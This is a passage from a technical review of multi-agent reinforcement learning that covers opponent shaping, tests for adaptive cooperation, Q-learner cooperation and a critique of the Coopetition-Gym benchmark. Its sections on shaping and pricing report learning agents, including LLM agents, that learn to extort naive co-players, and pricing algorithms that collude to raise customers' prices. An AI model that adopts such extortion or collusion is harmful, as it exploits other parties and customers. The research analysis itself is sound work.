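It then adds the contributions of all *B* episodes instead of averaging them. The M-FOS rule leaves out the factor 1/*B* for the current episode, so in Meulemans and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, with 16 parallel episodes, it gives immediate rewards 16 times too much weight relative to later ones.

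The agents played 20 episodes of ten rounds each. When they trained only against naive learners, the COALA-PG agent first induced the learner to cooperate, then exploited it towards the end. An agent with the same network but trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the beginning and earned less.

The outcome changed when three quarters of the co-players were naive learners and the rest were other COALA-PG agents. No agent knew which type it faced. The COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other while still extorting the naive learners. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from training, the COALA-PG agents failed to cooperate.

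This is because naive learners and shapers push an agent's policy in different directions. Against a naive learner, constant defection earns little, so the agent learns to reward some cooperation and becomes an extortioner. When two extortioners meet, each earns more by cooperating. With *p* = 5/7, for example, a player gives up 1 to cooperate and can expect about 1.43 back in the next round. Both therefore cooperate more, and extortion turns into mutual cooperation. A group of only shapers can remain in mutual defection, because no agent in it visibly learns from being rewarded.

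Meulemans and colleagues also studied this process with policies that look back one round, whose returns they could calculate exactly. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from it because a slightly different policy led naive learners to cooperate sooner. The new policies still cooperated fully with each other. Tit-for-tat is therefore not the best of these policies against a naive learner, but the ones that beat it are also stationary and look back only one round.

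Two shapers that play each other get roughly equal scores, but no more than the 1 that each would get if both always cooperated. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, two M-FOS agents averaged 0.99 each. Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG and M-FOS agents against each other and against naive learners, and the two types averaged 0.850 and 0.853 when they met.

The same algorithm was tested in CleanUp-lite, a game where cooperation takes many steps. Two players share a small grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. Each apple is worth 1 point. Apples grow more slowly as dirt builds up in the river, and they stop growing when there are three patches of dirt. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so each player would prefer the other to do it. A player can also zap the other, which usually freezes the other player for five steps.

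COALA-PG agents taught naive learners to zap less and to do more than their share of the cleaning. The learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods. Pairs of COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly, zapped each other less and earned more than pairs trained with the M-FOS rule. Meulemans and colleagues compared COALA-PG only with other learning algorithms. A simple stationary rule, such as "clean when there is dirt nearby and otherwise collect apples", might also do well in this game.

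### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy-gradient update. The update uses an action's advantage, the amount by which its return exceeds the agent's average return in that situation. If *A*₁ is the agent's advantage and *A*₂ the co-player's, the new algorithm replaces *A*₁ with

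*A*₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × *A*₂,

where β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an action costs the agent 0.5 and benefits the co-player by 1, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the new value is +0.5 and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action. If they add up to −2, the value is −1.5 and it becomes less likely to do so. The agent thus learns to help a co-player after good experiences and to withhold help after bad ones.

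Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two players' advantages, under certain assumptions about how the policies are parameterised. Their version needs no simulated updates, but it needs an estimate of the co-player's advantages, which requires information about the co-player's rewards.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played much like tit-for-tat, which is also a stationary rule that uses only the previous round. In a version of the Coin Game with a penalty of 3, they cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, and an agent that always defected couldn't exploit them.

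Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment in Commons Harvest, where seven players collect apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two players that harvest greedily. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94. This result is from the best of ten training runs. The alternatives were other learning algorithms, so the margin over the best stationary policy is unknown. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, which sums the other players' advantages, each multiplied by the agent's past advantages.

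### Inferring the co-player within an episode

More recent agents can adapt without updating their parameters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. These networks take the whole history of an episode as input. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed one-round policies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to work out what kind of co-player they faced from the moves alone.

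The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two training algorithms. They ended up defecting against each other if they trained only with each other, or if Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each game which co-player they faced. Although this information should make it easier to choose a good reply, it also removes the need to adapt during the game, and an agent that doesn't adapt gives its co-player no reason to reward cooperation.

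Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed policies, and it learned to find a good reply to each one within a game. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent still adapted its moves to what it saw. Finally, two extortionate agents trained against each other and moved towards cooperation.

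Even with its parameters frozen, the agent can do better across many co-players than it would by always taking the same action, as tit-for-tat does when some partners reciprocate and others always defect.

Language models can also shape each other's learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters, to play repeated games by choosing one-word actions. The naive copy updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaping copy updated only after five episodes and received a running count of how often each pair of moves had occurred.

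In a prisoner's dilemma, two naive models each earned 1 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. In this game and in Chicken, a shaping model taught its naive co-player to play in a way that the shaper could exploit. In a Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping instead helped the two models coordinate and raised their combined return. The effect of shaping therefore depends on whether the shaper earns more by exploiting its co-player or by helping it.

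Piche and colleagues also worked on language models in 2025. Weis and colleagues group Piche's method with LOLA, as one that explicitly models the co-player's next update.

### When other learning rules displace selfish learning

A shaping agent's success depends on a co-player that keeps trying to raise its own payoff. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, asked whether players would keep learning this way if they could adopt a more successful learning rule. Their selfish learner repeatedly tries a small change to its one-round policy and keeps the change if its payoff rises. In the same prisoner's dilemma as above, about 6 per cent of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

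The alternative rule, fairness-mediated team learning, usually keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are similar, and changes that reduce the gap when their payoffs are far apart. A player using this rule can escape from mutual defection even if the other player is selfish. It begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total, and then learns to cooperate mainly after the other player has done so, which prevents a large gap. Cooperation then becomes profitable for the selfish player too.

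Both goals are necessary. A player who cared only about the total payoff would cooperate unconditionally while the selfish player defected, and one who cared only about equality could remain in mutual defection, where both payoffs are equally low.

Pairs with at least one fairness-minded player usually reached mutual cooperation, which matches the joint constant benchmark in this game. McAvoy and colleagues also studied a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 9, a lone cooperator gets −1 and two cooperators get 3 each. Pairs with one fairness-minded player most often learned to take turns, averaging 4 each, 33 per cent more than under constant mutual cooperation. Rules that depend only on the previous round can also achieve this average.

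McAvoy and colleagues then let successful learning rules spread through a population. Selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise their policies, because fairness-minded players initially did worse while teaching selfish ones to cooperate. After about 60 opportunities, fairness-minded learning did better against both types of player and could take over from a starting share of one in a thousand. Selfish learning could persist in games where selfish pairs reached the highest total payoff, even if they divided it unequally.

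People may also resist the extortion that works on naive learners. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer. The computer had a generous strategy and an extortionate one, and full cooperation would have earned subjects the most money against both. Their cooperation rose from about 31 per cent in the first three rounds to 85 per cent in the last three against the generous strategy, but ended at 33 per cent against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when subjects knew that they were playing a computer, which suggests that they had refused to cooperate because the split seemed unfair.

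## Adaptive cooperation and how to test for it

A learner can earn more than the best fixed action without cooperating. The extra earnings count as adaptive cooperation only if the learner's policy responds to what its co-players do and leaves them no worse off than if the learner had played that fixed action.

Tit-for-tat can meet both conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns both players nearly 3 per round when the co-player evaluates its own actions over long blocks of rounds. Against the same co-player, the best fixed action earns each of them about 1.

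Other ways of beating a fixed action fail at least one condition. An agent that follows a schedule does not respond to its co-players. An agent that defects in the last round or exploits a slow learner gains by making its partner worse off. A boat that fishes only when fish are plentiful may raise everyone's catch, but it is responding to the fish rather than to the other boats.

### Four tests

An experimenter can separate these cases by changing the game and comparing returns.

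| Source of the gain | Replay the learner's recorded actions | Force a co-player to defect | Hide or move the last round | Co-players' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Gain remains | No response | Gain remains only if the timing still fits | Higher or lower |
| Last-round defection | Gain remains | Last move stays the same | Gain disappears | Lower |
| Exploitation | Gain may shrink | Response varies | Gain may remain | Lower |
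| Control of a resource | Gain remains if the resource is predictable | Response only to the resource | Gain usually remains | Often higher |
| Adaptive cooperation | Gain shrinks or disappears | Punishment, then a return to cooperation | Gain remains | The same or higher |

In a replay, the experimenter records the learner's actions in one game and repeats them in another, whatever the co-players do there. In the earlier example where half of all partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect, a tit-for-tat learner averaged 199.5 over 100 rounds and a constant cooperator averaged 150. Replaying the learner's recorded actions against a newly drawn partner earns about 126, because half the recordings come from a game with the other type of partner. The new game has to differ from the original, because a replay against the same deterministic partner reproduces the original game and its return.

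The learner in this example passes the replay test but fails the payoff comparison, because a partner that always defects gets only 104 from tit-for-tat, compared with 500 from a constant cooperator. The learner's surplus came from protecting itself, not from exploitation or cooperation. An average over all partners would hide this, so payoffs should be compared separately for each type of partner.

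Replay also fails to detect threats that no player had to carry out. Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, as two unconditional cooperators do, so the experimenter has to force a defection to tell them apart. In the table below, both players follow the same rule and cooperate until one of them defects once. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

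| Rule | What follows the forced defection | Forced player's return over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperation continues | 14 |
| Grim trigger | Both defect forever | 8 |
| Tit-for-tat | The players take turns defecting | 10 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect once, then cooperate | 12 |

Four rounds of unbroken cooperation would also earn 12. The defection therefore raises the forced player's total payoff against unconditional cooperators, lowers it under grim trigger and tit-for-tat, and leaves it unchanged under win-stay, lose-shift. Only win-stay, lose-shift both punishes the defection and restores cooperation without outside help.

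A forced deviation can also show whether a learner is responding only to the level of a shared resource. In a fishing game, the experimenter makes one boat overfish and then restores the stock to its previous level. If the learner carries on as before, it was responding only to the stock.

Horizon tests target players who know when the game ends. If each round has a fixed chance of being the last, no player can time a defection for the final round. Extending the game beyond the length used in training also means that a schedule that switches at a set round can no longer time its defection to the end.

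Drawing on Axelrod's work, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) wanted agents that are nice (they begin by cooperating), provokable (they try to avoid exploitation) and forgiving (they try to return to mutual cooperation). In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, they built such an agent for games in which no single move means "cooperate". The agent first learns a cooperative policy by maximising the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish policy by maximising only its own reward. During play, it estimates how much its partner gains by departing from the cooperative policy. Once the running total of these gains passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for *k* rounds and then cooperates again.

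The agent chooses *k* so that the partner loses more than it gained by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defection gains 2 and each round of mutual defection costs the partner 2, so one round of punishment only cancels the gain and two rounds are enough. Because the agent measures gains instead of matching moves, it doesn't punish a partner that cooperates in an unfamiliar way.

An agent can meet all three criteria without beating the best stationary policy. This agent's rule is stationary once the state includes its running total and the number of punishment rounds left. It also learned its cooperative policy from a reward that included its partner's payoff, so it doesn't show whether selfish learners would learn to cooperate on their own.

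### Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of selfish Q-learners with pairs of people. A lone defector got 50, a lone cooperator 12 and two defectors 25 each. The reward for mutual cooperation, *R*, was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. The algorithms remembered one round. Each pair trained until neither policy had changed for 100 million rounds, or for at most a billion rounds, and then played 1,000 more rounds without learning. Each setting was run 1,000 times. The human data came from earlier laboratory studies and a new experiment with 240 people.

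The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, with Q-learners first and people second.

| Discount factor | *R* = 32 | *R* = 40 | *R* = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve settings, even though the human figures include the rounds in which people were still learning the game. The difference was statistically significant in eight settings. When the algorithms explored much more during training, they cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people in the two settings with a discount factor of 0.95 and *R* of at least 40, but less than people in most of the others.

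The one-shot equilibrium yields 25 per round. The joint constant benchmark yields *R*, because no combination of moves gives a pair more than mutual cooperation does. With *R* = 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, a cooperation rate of 60 per cent yields at most 38.8 per round. The Q-learners therefore did much better than the equilibrium but much worse than two players who always cooperate.

Much of that cooperation was also odd. In this setting, 64 per cent of the algorithms learned what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two players with this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and average 36.5 each. A player who defects when both should cooperate gets 50 instead of 48, and both players defect in the next round, as they would have anyway. So a forced defection goes unpunished,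 and the play looks like a fixed schedule even though the rule reacts to the other player's moves.

Against a partner that also follows it, the rule earns less than the best fixed action, constant defection. A constant defector facing the rule alternates between payoffs of 50 and 25, averaging 37.5, while the rule's average falls to 18.5. The algorithms that learned the rule each earned about 3 per cent less than they would have by always defecting against the same partner.

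To estimate the algorithms' strategies statistically, the team made one algorithm deviate in three randomly chosen rounds and examined how the other responded. The estimates closely matched the rules that the team could read directly from the algorithms' tables of values.

The algorithms' responses depended on how they had trained. Those that kept the same partner almost never learned grim trigger. With heavy exploration and strong incentives to cooperate, win-stay, lose-shift, which is both provokable and forgiving, became their most common rule. When the team rematched algorithms within groups of ten, win-stay, lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger supported most of the remaining cooperation. Cooperation in these groups stayed below 10 per cent unless the discount factor was 0.95 and *R* was at least 40. People mainly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger when they cooperated.

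### How defectors can learn to cooperate

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that Q-learners can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Both players in their model use the same table of estimated returns. The initial estimates have to be optimistic, meaning that they rate cooperation higher than is justified before the players have tried it.

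An example with *R* = 40 and a discount factor of 0.9 shows the steps. Mutual defection forever is worth 250, mutual cooperation forever is worth 400, and alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 321. Suppose the players begin by defecting, with these estimates:

| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 300 | 320 |
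| Both cooperated | 350 | 360 |

As the players keep defecting, the 320 falls towards 250. Once it drops below 300, they cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now play win-shift, lose-shift, and alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This pulls the 360 down towards 321. Once it drops below 350, they also cooperate after mutual cooperation, and from then on they cooperate in every round.

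Learners here thus pass through win-shift, lose-shift on the way to full cooperation, whereas many of Kasberger's pairs ended with that rule. Much of the difference is probably due to the amount of exploration, since with more exploration, fewer of Kasberger's pairs ended with win-shift, lose-shift and more ended with win-stay, lose-shift. The proof covers learners that explore a little or not at all.

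Win-stay, lose-shift can only last if the discount factor is greater than

(lone defector's payoff − *R*) / (*R* − payoff for mutual defection).

This ratio is 2/3 when *R* is 40. It is 1 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the result doesn't apply to that game at any discount factor below 1.

Tit-for-tat isn't a stable outcome for these learners. It cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after a round in which only the other player defected. But a tit-for-tat partner will cooperate next in both situations, so the same action is better in both. A Q-learner would learn this and abandon the rule.

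Cooperation is easier when both players share one table, because they change their behaviour at the same moment. The theorem doesn't show how the learned rule would do against strangers. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round against a constant defector and averages 18.5 in Kasberger's game, whereas constant defection averages 25.

### Large populations

Cooperation can also depend on how much learners differ from each other. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners who all played each other. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 0.5 and raised the other player's by 1. Each learner cooperated with probability *p* after the other player cooperated and with probability *q* after the other player defected. After each round of games, every learner changed its *p* and *q* slightly in the direction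 that would most increase its average payoff.

If player 1 cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, player 2 cooperates in a share *q*₂ + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)*x*. Player 1's average payoff is therefore

*q*₂ + (*p*₂ − *q*₂ − 0.5) *x*.

Cooperating more increases a player's payoff only if the other player's degree of reciprocity, *p*₂ − *q*₂, is above one half. In a population with random initial strategies, it usually isn't.

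When all learners changed at the same rate, the population ended in constant defection with payoffs near zero. When learning rates varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.39, it reached a generous form of tit-for-tat. In both cases, learners first stopped forgiving defections. With varied rates, the slow learners were still likely to return cooperation (high *p*), which made reciprocity strong enough for cooperation to be beneficial. All learners then became more likely to return cooperation, and the probability of forgiving a defection later recovered to about one half.

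The final strategy has *p* = 0.999 and *q* = 0.499, the limits that the model's small error rate allows. Each learner earns about 0.499, just under the 0.5 it would earn under constant mutual cooperation. Reciprocity is now exactly one half, so the term in *x* vanishes and every strategy, including constant cooperation and constant defection, earns 0.499 against this population. The learners earn far more than they would at the one-shot equilibrium, but no single learner has an advantage over a fixed action.

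Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that were already cooperating, much as an experimenter might force a single player to defect. Cooperation could recover when learning rates varied, but they proved that it can't when the rates are uniform. Their learners had exact information about which change would raise their payoffs, while learners in most experiments have to estimate this from noisy returns.

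### Pricing algorithms

Two firms that sell similar products face a social dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Cooperation between them is collusion, which makes their customers pay more. The second condition for adaptive cooperation doesn't protect customers, because it applies only to the players.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered the previous round's. The team measured collusion with the index

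(average profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit).

The index is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium and 1 at the prices that maximise the firms' total profit. The firms could charge those prices in every round, so an index of 1 is also the joint constant benchmark.

The index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. In the setting that the team studied most closely, it averaged 0.85, and 64 per cent of pairs settled on constant prices. Another 24 per cent alternated between two sets of prices and had an index almost as high. The rest followed longer cycles and earned somewhat less. A pair at constant prices can't show a gain from varying its actions, because each firm is in effect playing a fixed action, and we can see whether the firms respond to each other only if one of them deviates.

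Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone don't prove collusion. Waltman and Kaymak had earlier found that Q-learners restricted output, which raises prices, and did so even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Such algorithms can't punish a rival for undercutting, so they had probably failed to learn the most profitable strategy.

The team therefore examined what happens after a firm cuts its price. The rival punished the cut for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level, so the algorithms pass the forced-deviation test for both punishment and forgiveness. In about half of the pairs, each algorithm was playing a best response to the other's final policy along the actual path of play. Across all pairs, an algorithm could have gained only 0.2 per cent on average by switching to its best response. Collusion also faded when the future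 mattered less, and the index fell to 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35.

These algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds with one partner to learn this. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) tested whether collusion would survive when trained algorithms were given new partners. The researchers trained 1,000 pricing policies in pairs, then matched them with policies they hadn't trained with for up to 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Each firm chose what type of policy to start with and how quickly to adapt it. The researchers then looked for equilibria, in which neither firm could gain by changing only its own choice.

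With equal costs, the index was about 0.7 in one equilibrium and 0.5 in another. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 0.8 with little or no further learning, so their collusion depended partly on familiarity. When one firm had 20 per cent lower costs, it chose to compete and collusion largely broke down. Calvano's team found an index of about 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but both firms in that study used the same learning settings.

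The Q-learners also colluded less when the evaluation ended after 3,000 rounds instead of 10,000. A last-round defection would produce the opposite pattern, since its percentage gain is larger in shorter games. This result suggests that the algorithms need time to adjust to a new partner.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between the trained policies. A threat is credible if carrying it out would be the punisher's best choice at that point. The algorithms in the 2020 experiment did punish, but they too very rarely chose best responses in situations outside their normal play, so the two findings are compatible. An algorithm may punish a price cut because it learned to do so in training, even if ignoring the cut would now be more profitable. This behaviour is responsive and can support high prices, but a rival or further training might undo it.

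### When learners fail to cooperate

Learners may also behave the same way with every partner. Pedersen and Crandall test for this in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (2026) with an adaptability score. The score is the lower of two ratings, one against partners inclined to cooperate and one against partners who are not. A rating of 1 means the agent earned the full cooperative payoff with the first group, or as much as possible with the second.

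Over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat scores 0.99 when some partners play tit-for-tat and others always defect. Constant cooperation scores 0 because it earns nothing from defectors, and constant defection scores 0.02 because it earns little from tit-for-tat. But if the cooperative partners never retaliate, constant defection earns 5 per round from them and its score rises to 1. The score therefore measures adaptive cooperation only when the cooperative partners retaliate against defection, and it should be reported with a comparison of the partners' payoffs.

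Pedersen and Crandall trained neural networks to choose among ready-made strategies in three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. With the usual training method, which allows only occasional random choices, the networks often settled on short-sighted strategies that didn't adapt. They scored higher when they first chose entirely at random and only later used what they had learned. An agent that commits early to defection encounters few situations in which cooperation leads to a higher score.

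Cooperation can fail even when nobody gains by being selfish. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) puts two agents in a small grid world with two locked doors and a single key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and each gets a further 1 if both doors are open. To earn the further 1, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. The other agent can't tell whether someone left the key or it was there from the start, so dropping it is a "hidden gift".

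All nine learning algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tested opened both doors less often than agents that chose every action at random, and several almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Acting at random with constant odds is a stationary policy, so on this measure the learners did worse than a very weak stationary benchmark. The task isn't a social dilemma, however, because an agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it.

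The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to a reward. The shared reward arrives long after the agent drops the key, and only if the other agent has learned to use it. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When Malenfant and Richards also showed agents their own previous action, those trained with a basic policy-gradient method succeeded much more often than random agents, although their results varied widely between runs. The more elaborate algorithms given the same information still failed. Correcting for how the shared reward changes as agents learn made the successful agents more consistent.

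Hidden gifts also limit what reciprocity can achieve. An agent can't reward a favour it didn't see, or punish a partner for withholding one. Always leaving the key behind may work better here than any rule that requires evidence of cooperation first.

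## The Coopetition-Gym experiment

Pant and Yu's benchmark, published in May 2026, directly compares learning agents with fixed actions. In five of its twenty simulated games, one learning algorithm earned on average 0.88 per cent more than a reference score that Pant and Yu describe as the highest return any fixed action can achieve. Their own formulas and tables cast doubt on that description. Even if it is right, the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm gained by adapting to other agents.

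### Five games of team effort

"Coopetition" is a term from business research for relationships in which the same parties cooperate and compete. In each round of every game, each agent chooses a level of cooperation between zero and a maximum. The five games discussed here are about collective effort.

| Game | Agents | Rounds | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamProduction | 4 | 100 | Agents share the output equally but pay for their own effort |
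| LoyaltyTeam | 4 | 100 | Sustained effort earns a loyalty bonus |
| CoalitionFormation | 6 | 150 | Agents that contribute less than 20 per cent face expulsion |
| ApacheProject | 5 | 60 | Volunteers maintain the Apache web server |
| PublicGoods | 4 | 100 | Agents can pay to punish free riders |

Pant and Yu fitted ApacheProject to the history of the real software project, and its simulated behaviour met 52 of their 60 criteria.

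The games share a basic payoff formula. If agent *i* contributes effort *a*ᵢ, between 0 and 50, the team's output and the agent's payoff are

*Q* = 25 × (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ)^0.7

π*ᵢ* = *Q*/*n* − *c* *a*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of agents and *c*, the cost of a unit of effort, is 1. Each agent pays the whole cost of its effort and receives only an *n*th of the extra output, as in the public goods game. Output also has diminishing returns, so doubling the team's effort raises it by about 62 per cent.

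### How loyalty works

The loyalty mechanism adds a bonus to this payoff:

bonus of *i* = θ*ᵢ* × (0.8 × average payoff of teammates + 0.3 × *c* *a*ᵢ).

The loyalty score θ*ᵢ* is the agent's average effort over a window of recent rounds (ten in LoyaltyTeam), as a fraction of the maximum. A loyal agent shares in its teammates' success and recovers part of what its own effort subtracts from its reward. If all four members of a team contribute the same amount for a long time, the formulas give these rewards per round:

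| Effort of each agent | Basic payoff | Loyalty score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 114 | 0.4 | 39 | 153 |
| 50 | 205 | 1.0 | 179 | 384 |

Pant and Yu argue that fixed-action policies can't exploit the level of cooperation that loyalty allows, because agents have to build up loyalty over time. But an agent that contributes 80 per cent in every round has a loyalty score of 0.8 once the window is full. The mechanism puts low contributors at a disadvantage, whether or not they vary their effort.

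The documentation for Coopetition-Gym's *LoyaltyTeam-v0* gives a different rule. An agent's loyalty rises by 0.02 times its cooperation rate in any round where that rate is at least 50 per cent. Below 50 per cent, loyalty falls by 0.05 times the shortfall. An agent that starts at a neutral 0.5 and always contributes 40 per cent would lose all its loyalty in 100 rounds, while one that always contributes 50 per cent would reach the maximum after 50. Under the paper's rule, the two agents would score 0.4 and 0.5. The best fixed action could therefore depend heavily on which rule the program uses.

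### A reward that includes other agents' payoffs

The agents didn't learn from their own payoffs alone. Pant and Yu trained them on what they call the integrated reward:

reward of *i* = π*ᵢ* + Σ *D*ᵢⱼ πⱼ + any bonus,

where the sum covers all the other agents. The documentation for Coopetition-Gym describes the weight *D*ᵢⱼ, which lies between 0 and 1, as agent *i*'s dependence on agent *j*. A software developer who depends on an app store, for example, does better when the store does well. If every weight is 1, all the agents want to maximise the team's total payoff and there is no dilemma.

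Smaller weights can also remove the dilemma. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, a player who contributes a token loses 0.6, while each of the three others gains 0.4. If the player's reward also includes the others' payoffs, each weighted by *D*, contributing a token changes that reward by −0.6 + 1.2*D*, which is positive when *D* is above one half. A selfish learner would then contribute everything, even without reciprocity or loyalty. Pant and Yu used weights of 0.64 and 0.86 in another of their games, which models a joint venture between Samsung and Sony.

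To see how much the weights matter, the experiment also included agents trained on private rewards, which put no weight on other agents' payoffs. In the five collective-effort games, the median return under private rewards was lower by 59.7 per cent of the integrated return. If the agents behaved identically under both rewards, each agent's weights would have to add up to about 1.5 to produce that difference. In Fehr and Gächter's game, weights of that size would almost exactly offset what an agent loses by contributing. The agents probably did change their behaviour, so 1.5 is only a rough estimate.

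Pant and Yu attribute much of the cooperation to the reward. They call it implicit cooperation because the weighted payoffs give each learner an incentive to contribute without communication. They also report that several algorithms trained on private rewards cooperated more than the equilibrium predicts. But the comparison with the best fixed action uses the integrated reward, so it doesn't show whether purely selfish learners would achieve the same result.

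### The learner and its returns

The successful algorithm was independent soft actor-critic, or ISAC. Each agent learns only from its own observations and reward. It has its own policy network (the actor) and two networks that estimate future reward (the critics). Using two critics is a standard precaution against overestimating the value of an action. "Soft" means that the training objective includes a bonus for randomness, which keeps the agent trying different levels of effort.

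Pant and Yu trained sixteen learning algorithms with the same settings in every game. They used seven random seeds at first and later added three. A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, so ten seeds give ten separate runs. The reference score comes from a baseline called Oracle_Loyalty.

| Game | ISAC's return | Oracle_Loyalty's return | Exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApacheProject | 5,539,736 | 5,484,826 | 1.00% |
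| CoalitionFormation | 424,560 | 421,152 | 0.81% |
| LoyaltyTeam | 124,120 | 123,359 | 0.62% |
| PublicGoods | 183,372 | 182,166 | 0.66% |
| TeamProduction | 90,548 | 89,390 | 1.29% |

ISAC did better with every seed in every game, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Its agents cooperated at 35 to 45 per cent of the maximum throughout the episode.

The gains are small enough to come from only a few rounds. In LoyaltyTeam, the surplus is 0.62 per cent of the return over 100 rounds, or about 0.6 of an average round's reward. In TeamProduction, it is about 1.3 rounds' reward. ISAC could therefore have played an almost fixed action for most of each game and earned all of its surplus near the beginning or the end.

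No other learning algorithm reached the reference score on average. The next best, a related algorithm called MASAC whose agents share information during training, averaged 1.19 million across the five games, compared with ISAC's 1.27 million. Only five of the learning algorithms beat the 0.61 million average of a version of tit-for-tat that copies a partner's previous level of effort. That average is hard to interpret because agents that all play tit-for-tat keep repeating one another's opening moves.

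### Whether the oracle is the best fixed action

Pant and Yu describe Oracle_Loyalty in their results as the upper bound for policies that play the same action in every round. When they describe the baselines, they call it the social optimum, which a program calculates from the game's parameters, taking the loyalty bonus into account. The two descriptions match only if the calculation finds the fixed action that earns the most when agents play the game.

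The benchmark has 101 constant policies, one for each whole percentage of cooperation from 0 to 100, and a simple way to check this would be to run them all and see which earns the most. Pant and Yu write that these policies can be used to calculate the highest fixed-action return, but they put the individual results in a data file instead of the paper. The paper's tables therefore don't show that the oracle earned as much as the best of the 101. Pant and Yu also caution that a score above Oracle_Loyalty is a strong claim that should be inspected.

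Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* defines the return as the undiscounted sum of all the agents' rewards, and its constant policies give every agent the same fraction of its maximum. If the 2026 study followed this protocol, the best of its 101 constant policies is a joint constant benchmark limited to a single shared level. Pant and Yu don't say that they followed it, and their training seeds differ from the ones it recommends.

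A team can beat the best shared level without changing its behaviour over time. Suppose the partner weights make agent 1's payoff count twice in the team's total reward and agent 2's count once. If agent 1 contributes one unit less and agent 2 one unit more, output stays the same and total reward rises by 1. ISAC could learn this split because it trains a separate policy for each agent, but none of the 101 policies allows it.

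### Payoffs that don't match the results

The result is especially puzzling in TeamProduction, where ISAC had its largest surplus, 1.29 per cent. According to the documentation for Coopetition-Gym's *TeamProduction-v0*, this game has no loyalty mechanism, and its reward is the basic payoff with a light penalty for severe free riding. If payoffs follow the same rule in every round, no sequence of actions can give the team more than the best constant joint action. The surplus must therefore have another source, such as unequal effort, an undocumented effect of past actions or an oracle that falls short of the best fixed action.

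The published levels of effort are also inconsistent. At a selfish equilibrium, an extra unit of effort must return exactly what it costs the agent. With four agents, this requires

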